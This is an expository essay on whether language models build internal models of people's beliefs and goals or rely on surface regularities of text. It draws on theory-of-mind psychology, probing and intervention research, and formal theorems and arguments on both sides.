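# Do language models learn models of people's beliefs and goals, or surface regularities of text?

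## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and much of it about people who do things for reasons. For example, a clerk hides a receipt because the auditor is coming, or a child looks for a toy where she left it. Trained models continue such stories sensibly and can often predict what a person would do next.

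Researchers disagree about what makes this possible. Some think training produces something inside the program that works out what people will do from what they believe and want. Others think it produces a large store of patterns in wording and events, which give right answers as long as the case resembles the training text. When circumstances change, a predictor that works from beliefs and wants can derive a new answer, while one that works from stored patterns will tend to repeat the old one.

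### How a language model is made

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to each next token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a training text runs "The clerk glanced at the camera and closed the", and the next word is "till". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "till" would have received a slightly higher probability. The procedure repeats this across all the training text. It doesn't specify any beliefs or goals, so if a model comes to represent them, it does so because representing them helps it predict the next token.

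The model at the end of this stage is called a base model. It does little except continue text, so after a question it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then train most models further, which makes them post-trained models. Keller and Eisenmann describe this as training on examples of instructions and responses, and then on human raters' judgements about which outputs are better. Some post-trained models, called reasoning models, also learn to work through a problem in written steps before answering. If a post-trained model predicts people well, that alone does not show that next-token prediction produced the ability, because the later training may have added to it.

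### A clerk and a till

An agent model is an internal model that derives a person's actions from that person's beliefs, goals and costs. Psychologists have long supposed that people have one. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children assume others choose whatever brings the most reward for the least cost. In their mathematical version, the utility U of a plan is its reward minus its cost, and the probability that someone picks the plan is proportional to exp(U/κ), where κ measures how noisy the person's choices are. When κ is small, the person nearly always picks the best plan.

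Take a clerk, alone in a shop, who can pocket 100 from the till. The clerk thinks that the employer will notice with probability p, and the fine is then 500. Taking the money also brings guilt worth g, whether or not anybody notices. So the utility of taking is

U = 100 − 500p − g

and the utility of leaving the money is 0. With κ set at 50, taking has a weight of exp(U/50) and leaving has a weight of exp(0), which is 1. Dividing the weight of taking by the sum of the two weights gives

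P(take) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/50)).

This formula is a forward model, the part of an agent model that goes from beliefs, goals and costs to a predicted action. A second predictor, for comparison, contains no formula. It was built only from data on clerks with p = 0.5 and g = 20, about 3% of whom take the money, and it predicts 3% whenever a clerk and a till come up.

| The clerk's situation | U | Forward model | Copy of usual conduct |
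|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of detection, mild guilt (p = 0.5, g = 20) | −170 | 3% | 3% |
| No chance of detection, mild guilt (p = 0, g = 20) | 80 | 83% | 3% |
| No chance of detection, strong guilt (p = 0, g = 150) | −50 | 27% | 3% |
| No chance of detection, very strong guilt (p = 0, g = 300) | −200 | 2% | 3% |

As long as every clerk faces an even chance of detection and feels mild guilt, nobody could tell the two predictors apart, however many clerks they watched. Their predictions differ when the camera breaks and the clerk knows it. The forward model recomputes, meaning it derives a new prediction from changed beliefs, goals or costs instead of assuming the usual behaviour.

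A predictor that recomputes need not expect theft as soon as nobody is looking. At g = 150 the unwatched clerk still leaves the money more often than not, and at g = 300 the unwatched clerk is slightly more honest than the watched clerk with mild guilt. Recomputing removes only the restraint that depended on whatever has changed, so restraint that came from fear of the fine disappears with the fear, while restraint that came from guilt remains.

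### Surface regularities, and why they are hard to rule out

The copying predictor relies on a surface regularity, a pattern in wording or events that can be used to predict the next words without representing beliefs or goals. "Clerks leave the till alone" is a crude example, and a model trained on a large share of the world's text could learn far subtler ones. Stories that mention a broken camera probably go on to a theft more often than stories that don't. A model that had learned this pattern would raise its estimate of theft when the camera broke, without computing anything about the clerk's fear of a fine. One changed case is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the clerk's beliefs or goals. The experimenter has to find a case where the pattern and the agent model give different predictions.

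The same difficulty arises in research on people. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and stopped each animation partway to ask which goal the dot was after. They compared the answers with the predictions of several agent models and of a shortcut that picks whichever goal the dot has just moved towards. For many paths, the shortcut and the agent models gave much the same answer. The experimenters had to add more complicated paths, some of them around a wall with a gap in it, to distinguish the two. If the dot went around the wall when it could have gone through the gap, participants thought it less likely that the dot was after the goal with a shorter route through the gap. An agent model that assumed efficient movement and allowed goals to change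 occasionally fitted people's judgements best.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues offer their calculus as an account of how people *think* others decide, and they restrict it to intentional behaviour, leaving out habits and reflexes. Real people do not always maximise utility. A clerk who has never stolen from the till in thirty years may not recompute anything when the camera breaks, and the predictor that gives 3% would then be right. A prediction therefore counts in favour of an agent model only if it changes when the person's behaviour would, which is a stricter condition than changing at all.

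### Running the model backwards

An agent model also allows inverse inference, which means working back from an observed action to the beliefs and goals that would explain it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after seeing the action is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the action if the explanation were true.

Suppose half of all clerks feel mild guilt (g = 20) and half feel strong guilt (g = 150). When there is an even chance of detection, about 97% of clerks with mild guilt leave the money, and nearly all clerks with strong guilt do. Seeing a clerk leave the money therefore raises the probability of strong guilt from 50% to only 51%. If the clerk leaves the money when there is no chance of detection, the probability rises to 81%, because only 17% of clerks with mild guilt would have done so, compared with 73% of clerks with strong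 guilt. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues draw the general lesson that an observer learns little about how much a person wanted a reward when the person refuses a plan with large drawbacks, but a good deal when the person refuses a plan with small ones.

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes a model that infers an agent's goal, then uses that goal to predict what the agent will do in new situations or under changed constraints. For the clerk who left the money while at risk of detection, the best forecast for an unwatched evening averages over the two levels of guilt and comes to about 55%. Even a predictor with a flawless agent model would still be uncertain, because the good behavior of watched clerks gives so little evidence of their motives. Some failures to predict people in new situations will come from too little evidence about motives,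 and those failures aren't evidence that the predictor lacks an agent model.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. According to The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions*, the term comes from a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978). They called the system of inferences about mental states a "theory" because nobody can observe those states directly and because the system yields predictions. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

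Premack and Woodruff recognized that this result had another possible explanation. Sarah had met similar problems in her own life and might simply have picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. This explanation parallels the surface-regularity view of language models. They held that associations govern what an animal or person expects in highly familiar situations and that theories take over in novel ones. A language model could well be mixed in the same way, using surface regularities in familiar cases and a model of beliefs and goals in novel ones.

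*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind strictly, as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model must apply across different subject matter and work both for predicting actions and for inferring the mental states behind them. The paper contrasts this with social proficiency, the ability to answer questions about people well, which a system might have without such a model.

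Sarah's test had another weakness. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) credits the point to replies by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. An observer who knows that the chocolate is in the basket can correctly predict that a hungry person will look there without considering that person's beliefs. A test can show that the observer is using the person's belief only if that belief is false. The same applies to the till, because the p in the formula is the clerk's own estimate of the chance of detection. If the camera has broken and the clerk with mild guilt doesn't know it, the forward model still gives 3%. A predictor that used the true chance of detection would wrongly give 83%.

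Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children in 1983. In the story, as retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's catalogue entry *Theory of Mind*, no child aged three to four pointed to the original place in both of the study's stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Wimmer and Perner then gave the character a goal, either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Someone in Maxi's position who means to lie will send the rival to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Of the children who had the belief right, 85% also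 worked out this consequence. This task comes closer to testing for an agent model than the question of where Maxi will look, because the answer depends on combining a belief with a goal.

The best-known version is the Sally–Anne task. In Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, so that a child who has lost track of the story doesn't count as failing to understand belief. Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials,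 while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both and pointed to where the marble really was.

In a false-belief task like this one, the subject must predict what someone will think or do when that person's belief differs from reality. Bloom and German warn against relying on such tasks too heavily. A child has to follow a narrative, remember two locations and understand the question, so failure may have nothing to do with beliefs. They regard success as informative, which seems right for a toddler or a chimpanzee. This is much less clear for a language model, because the story of Sally and Anne has appeared in print many times since 1985 and a model may have learned the answer along with the story. Researchers therefore use perturbations, which are small changes to a test's wording that either alter the right answer or should leave it unchanged. For example, if Sally stays and watches Anne move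 the marble, the right answer becomes the box.

### Looking inside

Besides studying a language model's answers, researchers can record all the activity inside the model as it processes a text and look there for a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules of the process that produced the data. For the record of a board game, the world model would represent the position of the pieces and the legal moves. For a story about a clerk, a large part of the world model would be an agent model of the clerk.

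A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. One could collect a model's activity on thousands of stories, label each story by whether the clerk believes the camera works, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which a probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activity from a single layer of a small model, Llama-3-8B. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it.

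To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers use an intervention, which means changing the network's internal activity to test whether a representation causes its output. They might leave the story unchanged, shift the activity that encodes "the clerk believes the camera works" towards its opposite, and check whether the model now predicts that the clerk will steal instead of acting honestly. If it does, and comparable changes elsewhere in the network don't have this effect, the representation helped produce the original prediction. This result may not extend beyond the stories tested.

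### Representing, predicting and acting

Discussions of whether language models "have" a theory of mind often conflate three questions that need separate evidence. The first, representing, is whether a model's internal activity encodes what a person believes and wants, which probes can address. The second, predicting, is whether the model uses those representations when it says what the person will do, which can be tested with interventions and with cases where surface regularities give a different answer. The third, acting, is whether such beliefs and goals also steer what the model does when it makes the choice itself. A model could put the chance that an unwatched clerk steals at 83% and still leave the money alone when given access to a real account, or it could predict that the clerk won't steal and then take the money itself.

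None of the three requires a view on whether language models are conscious or really understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann point out that "understanding" has no agreed definition, and that the same machine can count as understanding if judged by its performance but not if judged by its internal models. Whether the clerk's 83% is correct doesn't depend on which definition is used.

Everyday words such as "belief" are least secure when applied to how a model acts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether "belief" usefully describes what models do, and tested how well an inferred belief predicts a model's outputs. They found that the term is useful for highly capable models, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better as general capability rises. But a model may represent a belief without acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues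 (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had language models move through small grid worlds described in text, and estimated the models' beliefs about their surroundings from both the models' reports and probes. Information about the state of the world and the value of the available moves was often present more reliably than the models' behaviour suggested. The measurements do not identify the cause of each failure, so a wrong move could come from a missing belief or from a belief that did not affect the decision.

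## The argument that predicting text requires modelling people

A writer's beliefs and goals affect which word they write next, so a language model that could infer them from the earlier words would predict the next word better than one that couldn't. Training favours whatever improves prediction. According to this argument, training on enough text should therefore produce a model of the beliefs and goals of the people who write it and the people they write about.

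### Andreas's two claims

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defends a careful version of this argument. Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of what a text's author and the other people it mentions believe, desire and intend. Andreas also claims that these representations help cause the model's predictions, much as a writer's state of mind helps cause the writer's words. Andreas does not claim that the models are human-like in general.

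Both claims rely on a simple account of how people write. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms a communicative intention I with probability p(I | B, D), then produces an utterance U with probability p(U | I). The step from beliefs and desires to an intention is a forward model for the special case in which the action is writing. The language model is trained only on U. If it nevertheless learns the earlier steps, it has an agent model, but it may learn only that certain sentences tend to occur together.

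In one of Andreas's examples, a character called Pat watches a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was described as a physicist, the language model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat was described as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. The model was a post-trained version of GPT-3, so post-training may have contributed to this ability.

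### Averaging over possible authors

Probability theory gives the argument its formal core. The best prediction of the next token averages over everyone who might have written the text:

p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) · p(next | author, text)

The first factor is an inference from the words so far to the kind of person who would write them. The second is a prediction of what that person writes next.

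Suppose a text records a chess game by a player who is equally likely to be an expert or a novice. An expert makes a good move with probability 0.9 and a novice with probability 0.4. Before any moves, the predicted probability of a good move is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Each good move raises the probability that the player is an expert.

| Good moves so far | Probability that the player is an expert | Forecast of another good move |
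|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. After three good moves, a predictor that still gives a 0.65 probability that the fourth will be good has an expected loss of 0.75 bits on that prediction. A predictor that has inferred the player's likely skill gives a probability of 0.86, and its expected loss is 0.59 bits. Similar reductions are possible wherever the author's identity affects the next word, so training adjusts the model towards whatever computation produces them.

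That computation does not require a concept of an expert. In this example, a table that converts the number of good moves into a forecast would work equally well. An internal estimate of skill becomes useful when skill has many signs, such as the opening, the time spent on each move and the player's comments. With 20 signs, a predictor that does not represent skill would have to learn how the signs in each of 190 pairs go together, while one that does needs only 20 links, one from each sign to skill. Researchers have found an estimate of player skill inside a model trained on chess games, as described in "What models trained on games and orbits learn".

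Even so, inferring the author is only part of modelling an agent. The 0.9 in the example reflects what experts usually do. An expert letting a child win will play badly on purpose, and a predictor can derive that only if it represents what the expert wants.

Andreas's own experiment has the same limitation. It used an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without telling it who wrote what. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A probe recovered the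 author's type from the network's activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A-type articles, the network generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. This is clean evidence that the network inferred the type of author. But the imaginary authors list their beliefs at random and have no goals, so the experiment could not test whether a network learns about goals.

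Evidence from real text is slightly stronger. Andreas describes work by Lin and colleagues, who asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful after a standard introduction, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20% after one that contained conspiracy theories. The introductions gave no facts relevant to the questions. The models may have inferred that the author wanted to tell the truth, but a learned association between a scholarly style and accurate sentences could also explain the result.

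Andreas concedes that the experiments show only "narrow slices" of belief and desire, useful for specific tasks, and that they all used English. Learning a hidden variable from unlabelled data is hard, and models often learn the wrong one. A person's full set of beliefs and goals was also far too large for the few thousand tokens that models of 2022 could process at once. Finally, Andreas worries that planning can require an open-ended search, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot complete in a single pass. Today's reasoning models can work around this by writing out intermediate steps.

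### Predictors and simulators

Predicting a text may require abilities that its author lacks. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines an online list whose rows each give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The list's author could start with the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right processes the product first, so it would have to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, anyone can make an error without trying, but a model must know a good deal about a particular person to predict which error that person will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play a person, errors included, without being as error-prone as that person.

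The argument about errors also applies to false beliefs. To predict that Sally will look in her basket, a model has to track where she thinks the marble is separately from where it actually is, unless it has a shortcut. Yudkowsky also expects that a system trained on such a different and difficult task would not end up thinking as people do. If so, a language model's internal model of an agent might predict human choices well while working quite unlike a human mind.

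Readers who replied to the post objected that it draws a conclusion about the trained model from a point about the training task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, makes a related distinction by comparing AI with people, who can be described at the same level as predictors of their next sensation. Training may fail to produce an ability even if that ability would lower the loss. In the prime number example, factoring would lower the loss on the list, but Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't manage it for primes of any significant size.

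Other writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, prefer to call a language model a simulator. They compare it to the laws of physics, which govern people and objects alike but have no goals. A prompt sets up a scene, and the model continues it using regularities learned from text. The characters may pursue any goals, competently or not, and a better simulator doesn't have to produce cleverer characters. On this view, the model learns a general rule that covers how agents behave, and the prompt supplies each character's particular beliefs and goals. This explains how one model could continue both a story about an honest clerk and a story about a thief. But the view assumes that the learned rule works through beliefs and goals, when a rule made of surface regularities could also continue a scene, at least for a while.

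### Representation and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs and desires of their own. They begin with five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, with training as the selection process.

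For the condition on reasoning, they draw partly on an experiment by Musker and Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as a makeshift mop. The stories varied why somebody had made the object, its physical form, what its user wanted and what the user did with it. When any of these didn't suit a mop, GPT-4 was less inclined to call the object one. As with people, the object's form and the user's action affected the answers more than the maker's and user's purposes did. Musker and Pavlick were themselves reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, because they had only its answers as evidence.

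Much of the other evidence concerns colours, compass directions, places and the squares of a game board. It suggests that language models represent more than words. But a model could represent every city and still be unable to work out what a person will do, such as how a clerk will respond when a camera breaks.

Having beliefs and desires also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they regard behaviour in games as suggestive but not decisive. If models lack these dispositions, this section's argument would be only slightly weaker, because it concerns how models predict people rather than how models act.

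### Theorems about capable agents

Two results by researchers at Google DeepMind seem to show that a capable enough agent must learn a model of its world, not just that it has an incentive to. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a decision whose payoff depends on the state of its environment. Somebody then changes the environment, and the agent, knowing what has changed, must decide again without new training. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such local change and every random mixture of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which of the variables that affect the payoff cause which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the reconstruction are roughly proportional to the shortfall.

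The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a shop's owner can pay 40 to insure the till for an evening against a loss of 100. Insurance is worth buying when the chance of theft exceeds 40%. An experimenter forces a theft on a random fraction r of evenings and lets the clerk choose, under a working camera, on the rest. An owner who decides optimally starts to buy insurance when r passes about 38%. The experimenter, who observes only the owner's purchases, can then solve r + (1 − r)x = 0.4 for x, the clerk's own chance of stealing when watched, and gets 3%. The same method, with forced honesty instead of forced theft, gives an 83% chance of stealing when the camera is broken.

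The theorem requires that the decision doesn't affect the environment that determines the payoff, and that some changes alter the best decision. Its exceptions make up a negligible share of possible environments.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result about agents that pursue goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose rules stay fixed and whose state the agent can fully observe. The agent must handle every goal made of up to n successive steps, succeeding at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with

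|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.75 when n = 2, which barely constrains P, but at most 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Richens and colleagues extract the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues, because a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. They also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

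A next-token predictor in training satisfies some of the conditions and misses the most important ones.

| Condition | Next-token predictor in training |
|---|---|
| The decision doesn't affect the outcome (2024 theorem) | Satisfied, because somebody has already written the next token |
| The agent does nearly as well as possible after every local change (2024 theorem) | Not satisfied, because training lowers average loss on one body of text |
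| The agent knows what has changed (2024 theorem) | Satisfied when the text mentions the change |
| The agent achieves goals of several steps (2025 theorem) | Not satisfied, because training scores each prediction separately |
| The agent observes the full state (2025 theorem) | Not satisfied, because beliefs and goals are hidden |

Richens and Everitt explicitly distinguish succeeding under many changes from training on one distribution. Even unlimited data on two variables can show exactly how often their values occur together without showing which causes the other. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that training is sufficient to learn one. The section "The argument that surface regularities are enough" discusses this difficulty.

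A defender can reply that a large body of text is more varied than "one distribution" suggests. Cameras break in some stories, and in others the clerk finds out that the owner is watching. A model that predicts well in all these cases has adapted to many changes, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents that adapt to fewer changes will still have some causal knowledge, though less complete. This seems right for changes that people often write about, but training puts little pressure on a model to learn the effects of rare ones. If a predictor gives theft its usual 3% probability when the true figure is 83%, its expected loss is about 3.5 bits higher than it could be. If the camera is broken in one in a thousand stories about a clerk and a till, this error adds only 0.0035 bits to the average loss over all such clerk-and-till stories.

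The result about short-sighted agents does not prove that a next-token predictor needs no world model, because those agents output only a chosen action, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. A perfect language model would give the exact probability of every possible next token, and so would already contain a world model of text. Neither theorem shows whether it would also contain a model of the people who produced the text.

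### What the hidden state has to hold

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that reaching the lowest possible loss on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a model's hidden state, its internal activity at the current place in the text, will contain a belief state. A belief state is a compact summary of everything so far that helps predict the future. The "belief" is an ideal reader's estimate of how the text will continue, and is separate from the beliefs of anyone in the story.

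Their proof uses a language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB, both equally likely. C follows either first letter, so a perfect predictor can be in the same hidden state after A as after B. That state can't indicate how the sentence ends, but the predictor still gets the last letter right because it can look back at the first. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do this with attention, which lets each position draw on earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that attention removes the pressure to compress the past. They propose also training the model to predict its own next hidden state, and prove that success at both tasks would produce belief states.

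This result refutes the claim that a language model must store a compact summary of an author's mind to achieve low loss. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the language model uses an agent model. In Hu and colleagues' example, the first letter remains in the text, and a language model might likewise infer a clerk's motives again each time a prediction depends on them. Probing the hidden state at one position could then miss an agent model that the network as a whole computes.

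Next-token prediction can also reward a model for keeping information that it doesn't need for the next token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) discuss a sequence that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who joins partway and sees 01 knows that the random digit is next. A reader who sees 10 doesn't know whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both give even odds for the next digit. If it turns out to be 1, the first reader knows that 0 must follow, while the second now expects the random digit. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next digit equally well but do worse on the one after it.

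Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a harder sequence and found that it represented such histories differently. Distances between the ideal reader's belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token forecasts. The belief states could be read from all the layers together but not from any single layer. The researchers studied processes with at most five hidden states and didn't test whether the network updates its representations by Bayes' rule.

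How a network divides up such information may matter for predicting people. In later work, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026, *Transformers learn factored representations*) trained transformers on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes would have taken 242 dimensions, but the networks came to use about 10, enough to track each process separately. When the processes were not fully separable, the networks still began by representing them separately. This made their predictions less accurate, and they recovered the lost accuracy only gradually.

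A predictor that kept belief and motive apart in this way would make errors about the clerk. Suppose the clerk is equally likely to feel mild or strong guilt, and equally likely to believe that the chance of detection is 50% or zero. After the clerk leaves the money, the probability of strong guilt is about 60%. If we then learn that the clerk expected no detection, it should rise to 81%. A predictor that stored separate estimates of belief and guilt would stay at 60%, because it would not have kept track of how the two are related.

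Training can produce a predictor that ignores a goal stated in its input. Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on puzzles in which several paths lead out from a central point. The input lists all the links and names the start and the goal, and the network must write out the path between them. Only the first step depends on the goal, because after it only one link leads onward. The networks quickly learned the shortcut of following these links, which predicts every later step correctly, but they picked the first step at random. With five paths, that gives the right path one time in five. Transformers can represent the full solution, but Hu and colleagues prove that, for a network that has mastered the shortcut, learning the correct first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. Standard training methods perform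 very poorly on that task.

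## The argument that surface regularities are enough

Even if a model of people's beliefs and goals would help a language model predict text, training might not produce one. Some sceptics argue that text lacks the information needed to learn such a model. Others grant that the information is there, but argue that surface regularities predict text almost as well, so training may never produce the model.

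### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that text lacks the information needed to learn meaning. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate, and understanding as recovering that intention from the form. Training on next-token prediction provides only forms, so they conclude that a system trained on nothing else can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

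They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistics alone. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what the words refer to and has nothing useful to say.

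When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute the argument outright, because the argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text, and post-trained models have also learned from human raters. But failures as plain as GPT-2's can no longer be used to support it.

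In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model reads all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that this model could not work out a program's output. They concede that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which list inputs along with the correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these might learn what Java means.

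Stories contain something similar about people. "She knew the camera was broken and she needed the money, so she took it" gives a belief, a goal and the action that followed. Bender and Koller could answer that this is only more form, and that the model has had no contact with actual cameras. But an agent model doesn't need such contact. The formula for the clerk works as long as the chance of detection, the fine and the guilt are related in the right way to each other and to the predicted action, even in a system that has had no contact with money.

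Bender and Koller also argue that people constantly form new intentions, so an octopus that relied on memorized exchanges would need infinitely many of them and would eventually fail. This premise also supports a conclusion they don't draw, that a system that keeps succeeding as situations become less familiar can't be relying on memorized exchanges alone.

The popular version of this view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system that stitches together pieces of language it has seen "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", without reference to meaning. They argue that its text is not based on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

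The argument is persuasive about readers. People interpret words by building a partial model of whoever wrote them, even when no one did, so readers supply some of the meaning they find in a model's output. A plausible story about a clerk is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the clerk's beliefs. The argument is weaker about the inside of the model, because a network can compute something that isn't stated in its training data. In Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, the network inferred the type of author behind each article without being told who had written it. Keller and Eisenmann similarly blame misconceptions about optimization for the idea that such a simple training objective can produce only memorized patterns.

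### Many predictors fit the same text

A stronger argument is that even if text contains enough information to learn an agent model, training may still produce something else, because many different predictors fit the same text equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a simple language to show that models with the same loss can continue a string differently. The language consists of strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b. The string abaa breaks the second rule, so no training text begins with it, and a model's loss doesn't depend on how the model continues it. A model that had learned the first rule separately from the second would add two b's, but a model that added anything else could have the same loss.

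Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on this language and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the rule about order. The networks made the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while untrained networks never did. Other networks, given additional training that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour, reached the same loss on ordinary strings but made the numbers equal at very different rates.

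Few situations are strictly impossible in real text, but many are very rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for such cases, starting from an ideal model that can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. For any difference in average loss, however small, some other model stays within that difference of the ideal model but gets the task wrong, provided that the prompt is long enough. In the milder case of the clerk and the till, ignoring broken cameras raised a predictor's average loss by only 0.0035 bits. Underdetermination also affects models of the physical world. For example, one network predicted planetary orbits well without learning the law of gravity (see "What models trained on games and orbits learn").

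Since the loss doesn't distinguish between such predictors, which one a model learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Sceptics suspect a bias towards shortcuts, patterns that work on the training data and fail elsewhere. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, an early language model, as evidence. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when Niven and Kao added altered examples, each negating one part of an original, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on overlap in wording to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they built examples in which overlap was misleading, BERT scored well below chance, which shows that it was consistently applying the wrong rule rather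 than guessing.

Those models are old and had further training on examples of each task, but general-purpose models of 2023 still showed traces of the same tendency. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that they were less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones that seem equally complex to a person. They also did worse when the right answer was improbable text, even if the task had only one correct answer. A general procedure, correctly carried out, would be as accurate on a rare task as on a common one.

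Such tendencies can also produce right answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

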